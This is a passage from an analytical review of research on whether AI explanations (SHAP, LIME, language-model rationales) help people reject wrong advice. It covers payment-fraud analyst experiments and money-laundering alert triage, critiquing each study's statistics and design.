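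Across the 12 cars, people on average abandoned a right answer after wrong advice once and corrected a wrong answer after right advice 0.6 times. The advice therefore made them slightly less accurate overall, as one might expect when the AI was no more accurate than chance.

Seeing explanations made little difference to either kind of switch. The correlation between seeing them and switching from a right answer to follow wrong advice was 0.105, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. It corresponds to about 0.3 extra mistakes over the 12 cars.

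Matschak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a statistical model of how explanations might affect people. In the model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. Perceived transparency also had a direct effect that partly offset this increase. The coefficient from explanations to perceived transparency was 0.192, and the total effect of perceived transparency on following wrong advice was 0.173. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.03, which is very small.

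Following the advice may also have caused the attitudes, rather than the reverse, because participants answered the questions about trust and responsibility after they had judged all the cars. One question was whether the outcome was largely due to the AI's estimate, and someone who had just switched to the AI's answer several times could reasonably say yes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that feature attributions make people follow wrong advice, though it gives no sign that they help people reject it.

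### Making people commit or check first

Many researchers think people accept wrong advice from an AI because they rely on a general impression of its competence instead of examining each explanation closely. A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts this habit, for example by requiring an answer before the advice appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

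Taken together, the three forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is a concern for any organisation that wants the design to help its least careful reviewers.

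Later results show that committing to an answer first is not enough to prevent overreliance on the AI. Everyone in the loan study answered before seeing the AI's verdict, but GPT-4 users still gave up nearly nine in ten of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The chat that prompted people to check their own reasons did no better than the ordinary button version. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of the AI's recommendations.

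A more selective design, which Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested on 86 people, shows the advice only when it conflicts with the person's first answer. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, a task like checking a passport. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. The researchers compared this design with one that showed the advice alongside the photographs:

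| Share of all decisions | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Person made the AI's mistake unprompted, so saw no advice | None | 1.92% |
| Person rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The design more than halved the rate at which people accepted wrong advice that they saw. But when the person and the AI made the same mistake, the system showed no advice and the mistake went uncorrected. With these cases included, people agreed with the AI's mistakes in 2.82% of decisions, compared with 2.12% when the advice appeared immediately. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs. A fraud team using this method would still need another way to sample the cases on which its analysts and its model agree.

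Letting people request the advice did not raise accuracy either. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people asked for it in about a quarter of cases. They were more likely to follow advice they had requested, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

Being able to check an AI's answer may matter more than having to stop before accepting it. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The results in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fit this pattern. Its two experiments involved finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, meant to make people think for themselves, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more,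 probably because they made the answers easier to check. A list of SHAP values is less helpful for checking a loan decision or an intrusion alert.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a more specific check for drone alerts, which they have not tested. When the detector's confidence is low, the operator would have to match the assistant's claim to a trend in one of the plots before approving a countermeasure. This would at least make operators look at the evidence, but it would miss high-confidence mistakes, which the researchers deliberately included among their 20 alerts.

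### Changing the explanation as trust changes

A forced check takes time on every case, even when the operator is already sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested intervening only when a person's trust was unusually high or low. Lay people answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with 20 to 30 people in each experimental group. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned which answers were right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

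Trust strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's diagnoses. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers' system responded differently at each extreme. If trust fell below 5, it added an explanation supporting the AI's answer. If trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In one test, lay people used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. These figures cover cases in which the person's first answer differed from the model's:

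| Outcome | Same advice throughout | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, and the researchers found similar ones with a simulated AI and with the doctors. Showing the same explanations on every problem generally worked less well, and constantly showing the doctors supporting explanations reduced accuracy. Timing may explain some of the disappointing results in other studies of explanations, since most experiments show them regardless of what the person already thinks of the AI.

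The size of the benefit is less certain. People who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before their final choice, so the delay may have contributed. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even with no new information. Each intervention could also change a person's later trust, so the moments of high or low trust in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people or problems. This could bias the comparison despite the random assignment.

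High trust can be justified. If an AI is much more accurate than its user, giving the user reasons to doubt it could lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing a person's trust with the system's reliability. This would be a better trigger than a fixed threshold, but an organisation would need to know how reliable the system is for the cases at hand.

The method would be hard to use in most operational work. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, while an intrusion analyst may wait a long time for confirmation or never get it. Participants also reported their trust 30 times. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from session records, and the best estimates correlated only 0.51 with people's own ratings. None could reliably identify the moments of high or low trust, so for now users would have to keep reporting it.

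## Payment fraud review: two experiments with the same analysts

Most people in the vehicle, convoy and drone experiments were students or volunteers standing in for real operators. The evidence on payment fraud is more direct, because researchers have twice tested explanations on professional fraud analysts, using real payments and a fraud model already in service. Both experiments used the same three analysts and the same merchant, but their conclusions appear to conflict. In 2021, a risk score seemed to make the analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score helped, and the explanations mainly slowed the analysts down.

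### The review band and the explanation panel

The merchant's model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The system automatically approves 82.1% of payments and declines 3.2%. Analysts review the uncertain payments in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules flag. About 15% of the payments they review are fraudulent, so an analyst who declined them all would reject between five and six legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

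When an experiment called for an explanation, a panel below the payment details listed the six of the model's 111 inputs that had the largest effect on the score. Inputs shown in red had pushed the score towards fraud, and those in green had pushed it away. The researchers replaced technical names with plain descriptions and converted awkward units, such as seconds into days. Each explanation came from one of three methods, SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. The panel's format was always the same, so any difference between the methods had to come from the inputs they selected.

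LIME treats the model as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it explains a single case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, asks the model to score each one, and gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original. It then fits a simple formula that adds up a handful of weighted inputs. The best formula is the one that makes this total smallest:

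sum over all copies of: closeness to the original × (model's score − formula's score)²

The weights in that formula are the explanation. LIME therefore describes a simplified stand-in for the model, meant to be accurate only near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model behaves in a complicated way even there, there may be no simple formula that represents it faithfully. LIME also generates the copies randomly, so two runs can give different explanations unless the user fixes the random seed, as the fraud researchers did.

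TreeInterpreter works only on models made of decision trees. Its page on PyPI, the public library of Python software, defines a prediction as a base value plus one contribution from each input. The program follows a payment down each tree. At each split, the tree tests one input and the average score of the remaining payments changes. The program attributes that change to the input tested.

Consider again the model in which a payment's risk is 0.10 if neither the address nor the device is new, 0.30 if only the address is new, 0.20 if only the device is new and 0.60 if both are. If the four kinds of payment are equally common, the average risk is 0.30. Among payments with a new address it is 0.45. A tree that asks about the address first would therefore give the address 0.15 (from 0.30 to 0.45) and the device 0.15 (from 0.45 to 0.60). A tree that asks about the device first makes identical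 predictions but divides the credit differently:

| Method | New address | New device |
|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter, address first | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| TreeInterpreter, device first | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| SHAP | +0.175 | +0.125 |

SHAP averages the two orders. Its shares are smaller than in the earlier example because they start from the average payment instead of one with neither risk factor. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that using a single order can give a feature less credit when it matters more. In their example, a disease model changes so that a cough matters more. The cough moves to the top of the tree, and its credit falls from 40 points to 25. A forest contains many trees with different orders, which should reduce this problem somewhat.

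The explanation method made a large difference to what the analysts saw. On the same payments, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their inputs, LIME and SHAP shared 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%, or fewer than one and a half inputs out of six. LIME used only 34 of the 111 inputs across its explanations, and one input appeared in nine out of ten of them.

### The 2021 experiment: half the payments were fraudulent

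*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared the analysts' decisions when they saw the payment data alone, the data with the model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation. The researchers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, drew 1,300 payments from the review band, with 200 for each of the first two conditions and 300 for each explanation method. They chose the sample so that about half the payments were fraudulent. The analysts could only approve or decline.

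| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |

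Much of the difference in accuracy between conditions could be due to chance. The study counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.10, a looser standard than the usual 0.05, and only one difference in accuracy met it. The analysts did worse with the score than with the data alone (p = 0.08). Explanations recovered part of that loss, raising accuracy by 5.5 to 8.7 points over the score alone, but none of those gains was significant. The differences in the share of frauds caught and of honest payments declined were not significant either.

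The results on speed were firmer. Analysts decided about 15 seconds faster with the score than without it (p < 0.01), and each kind of explanation also made them faster than the data alone. Explanations made no significant difference to speed compared with the score alone. Analysts decided significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with the other two explanation methods.

Even the one significant result on accuracy is weaker than it looks. The published rates imply that 46% of the data-only payments were fraudulent, compared with 53% of those shown with a score. The analysts approved about three-quarters of payments in both conditions, so more fraud in a sample would lower their accuracy even if their judgement stayed the same. If half the payments in each condition had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 60% with the data alone and 53% with the score, a gap of seven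 points instead of eleven. The smaller gap might not have met the study's significance threshold.

The analysts missed almost two-thirds of the frauds even in the condition where they performed best. They may have approved so many payments because most of the payments they review at work are legitimate.

### The 2022 experiment: normal fraud rates and placebo explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the Feedzai researchers, tried to make the test more like the analysts' job. They kept the fraud rate at its natural 15%, let the analysts escalate payments, and showed 500 payments in each of seven conditions. The payments came from the same historical records, but no analyst saw a payment they had already judged in 2021.

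Two of the conditions were placebos. One panel listed random inputs, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the number of cents in the price or whether the amount contained a 4, each coloured red or green at random.

| Information shown | Average time | Escalated | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 seconds | 5.9% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
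| Data and score | 51.3 seconds | 2.2% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| With SHAP | 67.3 seconds | 3.2% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 seconds | 2.8% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| With LIME | 57.7 seconds | 2.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| With random inputs | 56.3 seconds | 1.2% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | 62.2 seconds | 1.6% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

The score cut the average time by 28 seconds (p = 0.0001) and raised accuracy by almost six points (p = 0.03), mostly because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy, and the analysts escalated about as often. SHAP slowed them by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). LIME slowed them by six seconds, which could be due to chance.

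Those times include an allowance for escalated payments. When an analyst escalated a payment, the researchers assumed that a senior colleague would decide correctly and added ten minutes for the effort. They describe the fall in escalations as a major reason for the faster decisions. If the averages include the full ten minutes, escalations account for about 35 seconds per payment with the data alone and 13 with the score. Fewer escalations would then account for roughly 22 of the 28 seconds saved, and the analysts' own time would have fallen only from about 44 seconds to 38.

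The same subtraction changes the results for the placebos. Analysts spent about 42 to 49 seconds of their own time on a payment with a real explanation and 49 to 53 with a placebo. Their own time was about the same with SHAP and with random inputs (48 and 49 seconds). The average time was longer with SHAP because analysts escalated less often with random inputs. Amarasinghe and colleagues noticed the longer average and suggested that the analysts had learned to ignore the panel by the end, but given how close their own times were, they probably had not.

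Explanations did make the analysts feel better informed. They reported being sure of their decision for 12% of payments with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a real explanation, though the small increase for SHAP was not significant. They felt surest with LIME, which in 2021 they had rated the least helpful for deciding quickly. With placebo explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than the raw data, even though they still had the same data and score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but they did not escalate more often when the explanation was useless.

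Showing analysts more than the score may have led them to miss more fraud, and this possible harm deserves more attention than it received. Each condition contained about 75 frauds. The analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone, about 30 with each real explanation and only 22 with the irrelevant facts used as a placebo. The differences for the real explanations were not significant. The paper describes the placebo results as similar to the others, but the gap between 37 and 22 is large. Analysts also declined fewer payments when they had an explanation (p = 0.03), except with TreeInterpreter. Perhaps any extra panel made them more willing to approve payments, or perhaps they grew more lenient as the experiment went on.

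### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a merchant loses more by shipping goods to a thief than by annoying a customer, and more on a large order than on a small one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret (PDR), the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have brought in:

PDR = (cost of wrong declines + cost of missed frauds) ÷ value of all the honest payments

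The researchers set the weights from the merchant's records and the analysts' advice. An honest payment is worth four times its price, once for the sale and three times for the customer's future purchases. A wrong decline has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, so its expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. A missed fraud costs three times the price, because it can attract more thieves and bring penalties from card companies. The paper lists this last weight as −3, but it must be +3 because the formula adds up costs, and a negative weight would make every missed fraud improve the result.

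Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100 each, eight honest and two fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 8 × $400 = $3,200.

| One mistake | Accuracy | Cost | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an honest payment | 90% | $80 | 2.5% |
| Approving a fraudulent one | 90% | $300 | 9.4% |

With these weights, approving a $100 payment costs $300 × p on average, where p is the chance that it is fraudulent, and declining it costs $80 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.21, so the analyst should decline when the chance of fraud is above 21%.

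The analysts were worth having because they stopped some of the expensive mistakes. If the payments were all about the same size, approving everything would produce a PDR of 13.2%, worse than the analysts' 8.9% to 11.6%. Accuracy doesn't show this benefit, since at the natural fraud rate, approving every payment without review would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts were in any condition.

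PDR was 9.5% with the data alone, 8.9% with the score, 9.7% to 11.6% with real explanations, and 9.0% and 9.7% with the placebos. None of these differences was significant. The score's gain in accuracy hardly affected PDR because it came from fewer wrong declines, which cost less than missed fraud. The researchers tried many other weights, including setting the cost of a missed fraud at one to six times the price, and still found no significant difference.

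That isn't good evidence that the explanations were harmless. With LIME, analysts lost nearly a third more than with the score alone (11.6% against 8.9%), which would matter a great deal to a merchant if the difference were real. PDR is also a noisy measure, since one $2,000 order counts as much as twenty of $100. The paper reports how likely the experiment was to detect differences in decision time, but not in PDR.

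No fixed set of weights would suit the whole year, either. The analysts told the researchers that managers often change the goal, for example during the Black Friday rush, when orders have to move faster.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues blame the simplifications in the 2021 experiment, especially its artificial fraud rate. The table below shows how much the fraud rate matters, using the published shares of frauds caught and honest payments declined in 2021 to calculate the results at other rates. It assumes that the analysts would have behaved the same way and that all payments were the same size.

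| 2021 behaviour | Accuracy at 50% fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud | PDR at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 52.7% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With SHAP | 59.5% | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| With LIME | 58.5% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| Approving everything | 50.0% | 85.0% | 13.2% |

When 50% of payments are fraudulent, the analysts are most accurate with the data alone. If the rate is 15% and they behave the same way, they are more accurate with any of the explanations, because they declined fewer legitimate payments when they had one and legitimate payments now make up most of the total. Measured in money, the results with the data alone, SHAP and LIME are nearly equal. A researcher could report that explanations hurt, helped or did nothing, depending only on the fraud rate and the cost of each error.

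But the fraud rate does not explain the main disagreement, which is over whether the score helped. At a 15% fraud rate, the analysts in 2021 would still have been about five points less accurate with the score than without it, whereas in 2022 they were almost six points more accurate with it. Either the analysts behaved differently in the two experiments, or one of the results was a fluke.

The analysts had some reason to behave differently, because raising the share of fraud from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds that any given payment is fraudulent by 5.7. A payment that would normally have a 20% chance of being fraudulent had a 59% chance in the balanced sample, but its score stayed the same. Analysts who read the scores as they did at work would have approved too many payments. That could explain why they caught fewer frauds with the score in 2021, but not why they also declined a larger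 share of honest payments (18 of 92, compared with 17 of 108). The difference for honest payments is small and may well be chance.

The option to escalate may also have mattered, because analysts could escalate payments they were unsure about and the researchers counted those decisions as correct. By 2022, the analysts had also been through one similar experiment.

The two experiments' findings on explanations differ less than the second paper suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, reported that the gain was not significant. Neither experiment found that explanations reliably improved decisions beyond the score alone, and both found that analysts worked faster with the score than without it.

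### Three analysts and a fixed order

Both experiments used the same three analysts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used different people. No one else was available to do this job for the merchant. The researchers assigned payments to conditions at random, and the effects on speed remained after they adjusted for differences between the analysts. One slow analyst is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the experiments can't show how other analysts would have reacted.

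Interviews after the 2022 experiment suggest that a fourth analyst might well have reacted differently, because the first three each used the panel differently. One found that it could point to data worth a closer look, but took it seriously only if it kept making sense. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked much faster as a result. The third read the explanations carefully, double-checked them, and expected to work faster after learning to trust them.

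The order of the conditions is a bigger problem. The analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the score, then with the explanations, beginning with SHAP and ending with the placebos. If they got faster with practice, some of the improvement that seemed to come from the score came from practice. The measured delay from explanations would then be too small, since practice would have offset part of it. The rise in confidence is even harder to interpret because it happened gradually as the experiment progressed. If LIME was the last of the real explanations, as its place in the paper's tables suggests, its high ratings may be partly due to timing. But practice can't fully explain the rise, since confidence fell again with the placebos.

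Some features of the experiment could have exaggerated the delay. At least some of the analysts seem to have checked the panel's claims more thoroughly than they would have at work. The analysts also had fewer payments to review in the time allowed, which one of them found much less stressful than the real job. They normally receive regular feedback on their performance, including examples of payments they got wrong, but the experiment gave them none, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading. A longer trial with feedback might have a better result.

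### What the analysts asked for

The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against other data on the payment or their team's usual practice, and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. One wanted all the important facts in a single window, to avoid scrolling. The analysts also suggested using the explanations to put the most relevant data first on the screen, so that the panel would save them time instead of giving them more to read.

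A list of six inputs does little of this. It was arguably always better suited to evaluating models. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME could help non-experts choose the better of two models, and used it to show that a text classifier with 94% accuracy relied on meaningless words such as "Posting". A developer who sees many strange reasons like this learns that the model is faulty. But an analyst reviewing a payment already knows that the model is unsure about it, and has to find out whether the buyer is committing fraud.

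Newer systems come closer to what the analysts asked for, but few researchers have tested them with analysts. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes software that finds similar past payments and has a language model explain why their scores differ from the current payment's score. A separate program checks the explanation against the recorded evidence before anyone sees it. The evaluation measured how reliable the evidence was and compared the system with the same language model working without guidance, but it did not measure whether analysts made better decisions.

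The most impressive figures from live work come from the Chinese online retailer JD.com. *SHERLOCK* (2025) reports a randomised test in which 80% of requests went to a system that used a language model to analyse the case. The other 20% went to the old system, which turned the model's most important inputs into stock sentences, like a written version of the red and green panel. Reviews took an average of 3.1 minutes with the new system and 15.2 with the old. Experts accepted the new system's analysis 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the old system's.

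Neither figure measures whether the decisions were just as good. If they were, saving 12 minutes on every case is a large gain. In the loan study, people who chatted with GPT-4 also agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. The JD.com test changed both how the software analysed cases and how it explained them, so it can't separate the effect of clearer explanations from that of better analysis.

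Analysts who look for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds, had similar complaints about feature attributions. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), they found SHAP charts slow to read, partly because they needed to know how the model defined its inputs. Their employer's system then added short written summaries of details such as a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's usual level. The analysts said this helped them decide sooner whether an alert deserved a deeper look. This feedback from working analysts is useful, but it may not mean that their decisions improved, since the fraud analysts in 2022 also reported confidence when their decisions had not improved.

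The best recent result with working professionals comes from outside payments. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 14 analysts from two provincial securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. With reports that set out the evidence on each company claim, the analysts detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43.1% faster, without significantly more false alarms. They particularly valued having evidence for each claim instead of a verdict on a whole document, which is close to what the fraud analysts had asked for.

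These effects are much larger than any in the payment experiments, but nobody saw the system's verdict without the evidence, so the verdict may have caused most of the effect. The description of the experiment is also puzzling. It says that the 14 analysts were assigned to two conditions, but that 92.9% of those who used the reports found them useful. That is 13 out of 14, which would mean that all the analysts used them.

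Evidence specific to payment fraud review remains scarce. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) finds that claims about language models helping reviewers rest on tests of individual cases, and calls for controlled measurements of reviewers' accuracy, workload and over-reliance. It cites *FAA Framework*, with 500 investigated cases, as one of the most detailed examples, but that evaluation graded the evidence in the software's reports, not the decisions of people who read them. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* also leaves a study with fraud analysts to future work.

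Basic facts about the work are hard to find. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on instant-payment systems and the teams that review suspicious transfers. It reports finding no public source for how long a review takes, so it assumes a median of six minutes. It also had to assume how often analysts are right, and it set the rate of wrongly refusing an honest payment at 3%. In the 2022 experiment, the three analysts judged card purchases and wrongly declined 12% with the score and 8% to 12% with a real explanation.

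## Money-laundering alerts: evidence summaries and written rationales

A payment fraud analyst judges one purchase, usually in about a minute. Money-laundering investigators look for customers who disguise the criminal origin of money, which can mean studying months of transactions across many accounts. They usually also have to explain their decisions in writing, and language models can now draft these explanations. Very few studies have measured whether the drafts improve the decisions.

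### From alert to report

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes how a European bank handles money-laundering alerts, based on 23 interviews in 2020 and 2021. The bank runs every transaction through 70 to 100 fixed rules, and a transaction that meets one produces an alert. Coordinators, who are often former investigators, hand out the alerts in batches with deadlines. An investigator studies the customer and the transactions, then closes the alert with a written comment or escalates it to a more advanced team. That team may combine several alerts into one case, which it closes or reports to the authorities.

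The test for reporting is suspicion, a much weaker standard than proof. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, lists several grounds for reporting transactions of $5,000 or more. One is that the activity is unusual for the customer and the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the facts. An investigator therefore has to look for innocent explanations as well as signs of crime.

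US banks generally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if they have not identified a suspect. The report has to explain the suspicious activity, and the bank must not tip off the customer. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites an official estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 minutes and more than five hours.

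Much of the evidence isn't in the original alert. *AMLBench* (2026) describes how real investigations start from limited clues and grow through repeated queries, as each answer leads to new accounts. A harmless-looking transfer may matter only because of where the recipient sent the money next. This is a problem for any explanation that lists the inputs to a single score, and for any summary that software prepares before the investigator asks a question.

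### Why the true answer is usually missing

Banks rarely learn whether a customer they reported was laundering money, whereas merchants often learn that they missed a fraud when the cardholder disputes the charge. Almost nobody rechecks customers whose alerts didn't lead to a report. Gerlings and Constantiou cite estimates that about 5% of alert investigations lead to a report, and that law enforcement investigates about 10% of reports. At those rates, 1,000 alerts lead to 50 reports and five official investigations, which may take months.

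The common claim that over 90% of alerts are false positives is mostly based on the share of alerts that investigators close, and some of those may have involved laundering. A report is also not necessarily a mistake if the customer turns out to be honest, since the bank only needed grounds for suspicion.

Developers can avoid the problem by training a model to predict which alerts investigators would report. As with card fraud, the model can then learn the investigators' mistakes. If investigators also read the model's explanations before deciding, agreement between the two can rise without either becoming more accurate.

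An auditor has no true answer to compare the decision with, and can only judge whether it was reasonable given what the bank knew. The written reason is therefore important, but the rules on it differ. FinCEN (2025), the US financial-crime agency, says banks need not document a decision not to report, and that a short statement is usually enough if they do. The European Union's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024), part of a regulation that applies from July 2027, requires a record of every assessment, including the facts considered, even if no report follows.

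A risk score is a poor substitute for that record. The bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied let a model close the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. But the model left only a score in place of the comment an investigator would have written. Staff worried about how they would explain a closure if an auditor asked, or if the same customer came up in a later case.

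### A triage system that cites its evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes software that recommends what to do with an anti-money-laundering (AML) alert and writes the reason at the same time. It first gathers the bank's policies and guides to laundering methods, the customer's profile, the rule that triggered the alert, the related transactions and similar past cases. Filters narrow the search by customer, period, type of alert and the user's access rights. A search program then ranks the remaining material by relevance, removes near-duplicates and takes a set number of items of each type. Each item has a permanent label.

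A language model then fills in a fixed form with a recommendation to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, its confidence, and a short rationale that cites at least one labelled item in every paragraph. It must list contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. It also suggests next steps, such as checking related accounts.

Another program confirms that each item cited in the draft exists and compares the draft's amounts, dates and thresholds with the evidence. If the draft gives a total of $9,000 but the cited transactions add up to $6,000, the program sends the error back to the model, which writes another draft.

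A draft can pass these checks even if the cited evidence did not influence the recommendation. Torres and colleagues call such citations decorative and test for them by changing the case and rerunning the model. They may alter a fact the rationale relied on, for example by deleting a transfer to a high-risk account, and check whether the outcome changes. They may also remove a cited item and check whether the model adjusts its reasoning. The investigator sees a few of the changes that passed, presented as conditions that would change the recommendation.

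This is a sensible way to test faithfulness, but the paper's version has two weaknesses. A separate set of rules or a scoring model determines whether an altered fact changes the outcome, so the condition shown to the investigator may describe that separate system better than it describes the language model that wrote the rationale. The removal test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because it partly measures whether the model stops citing the missing item, and the checking program already rejects citations of items that aren't there.

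### Results on synthetic alerts

Banks can't readily share customer records, so Torres and colleagues used synthetic ones. Their main dataset imitates records from the bank Spar Nord and contains 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among artificial payments. They trained the system on the earliest 70% of alerts, tuned it on the next 10% and tested it on the rest. They created the policy documents and past-case summaries themselves.

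| Method | Escalated alerts that were suspicious | Suspicious alerts escalated | Citations that existed | Sentences supported by their citations | Passed the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | – | – | – |
| Model using totals and counts | 42% | 66% | – | – | – |
| Model using the transaction network | 46% | 71% | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% | 39% |
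| Language model with evidence | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% | 57% |
| Full system | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% | 76% |

For every 100 suspicious alerts, the rules would escalate about 433 alerts to catch 78, while the full system would escalate about 142 to catch 75. The full system would save a lot of work, but the network model, which writes no rationale, comes fairly close, escalating about 154 to catch 71.

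Giving the language model evidence made the largest difference. Some of that improvement was built into the comparison, because the model working alone had no policy documents to cite. Adding the counterfactual checks raised the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious by only four percentage points. The paper gives no margin of error and doesn't name the language models or the dataset used for the table.

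A sentence counts as supported if the cited item contains the names and numbers it mentions, even if the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. About one sentence in eight failed even this lenient test.

No investigators used the system. Torres and colleagues plan to test it on a bank's own alerts and have experts assess the counterfactuals. Their results so far are evidence about how to produce better-documented drafts, but the study did not measure what readers do with them.

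### One invented alert on two screens

Suppose a customer receives £18,400 from 11 people in a week and sends £17,900 to a foreign company within two days. Her account normally receives £1,200 a week. She is the treasurer of a choir, and the money is for a concert tour. A note in her customer file mentions the choir, and nine of the 11 people also paid her for a tour 14 months ago. But the software checks only the last 180 days of payments, so it counts all 11 as new senders.

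The first screen follows the format in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), which sends the three largest SHAP values with each alert, along with a comparison with the account's past behaviour and the results of two anomaly detectors:

| Risk score: 0.91 | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent on within two days | 97% | +0.31 |
| New senders | 11 | +0.22 |
| New foreign recipient | Yes | +0.12 |
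| Incoming money compared with usual | 15 times | – |
| Anomaly detectors above threshold | Both | – |

The second screen uses the format that Torres and colleagues propose:

> The recommendation is to escalate. The customer received £18,400 from 11 new senders (item T1) and sent 97% of it abroad within two days (item T2). This matches the bank's description of a pass-through account (item P4). Nothing in the customer's profile explains the payments (item K2). The purpose of the transfers is unknown. Evidence of a shared purchase would change the recommendation to "dismiss".

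Item K2 is the form she completed when she opened the account. The search program did not retrieve the later note about the choir.

| Possible error | With feature scores | With a cited rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the senders are not new | The investigator has to find the payments and search further back | Opening T1 shows the senders' names and the 180-day limit |
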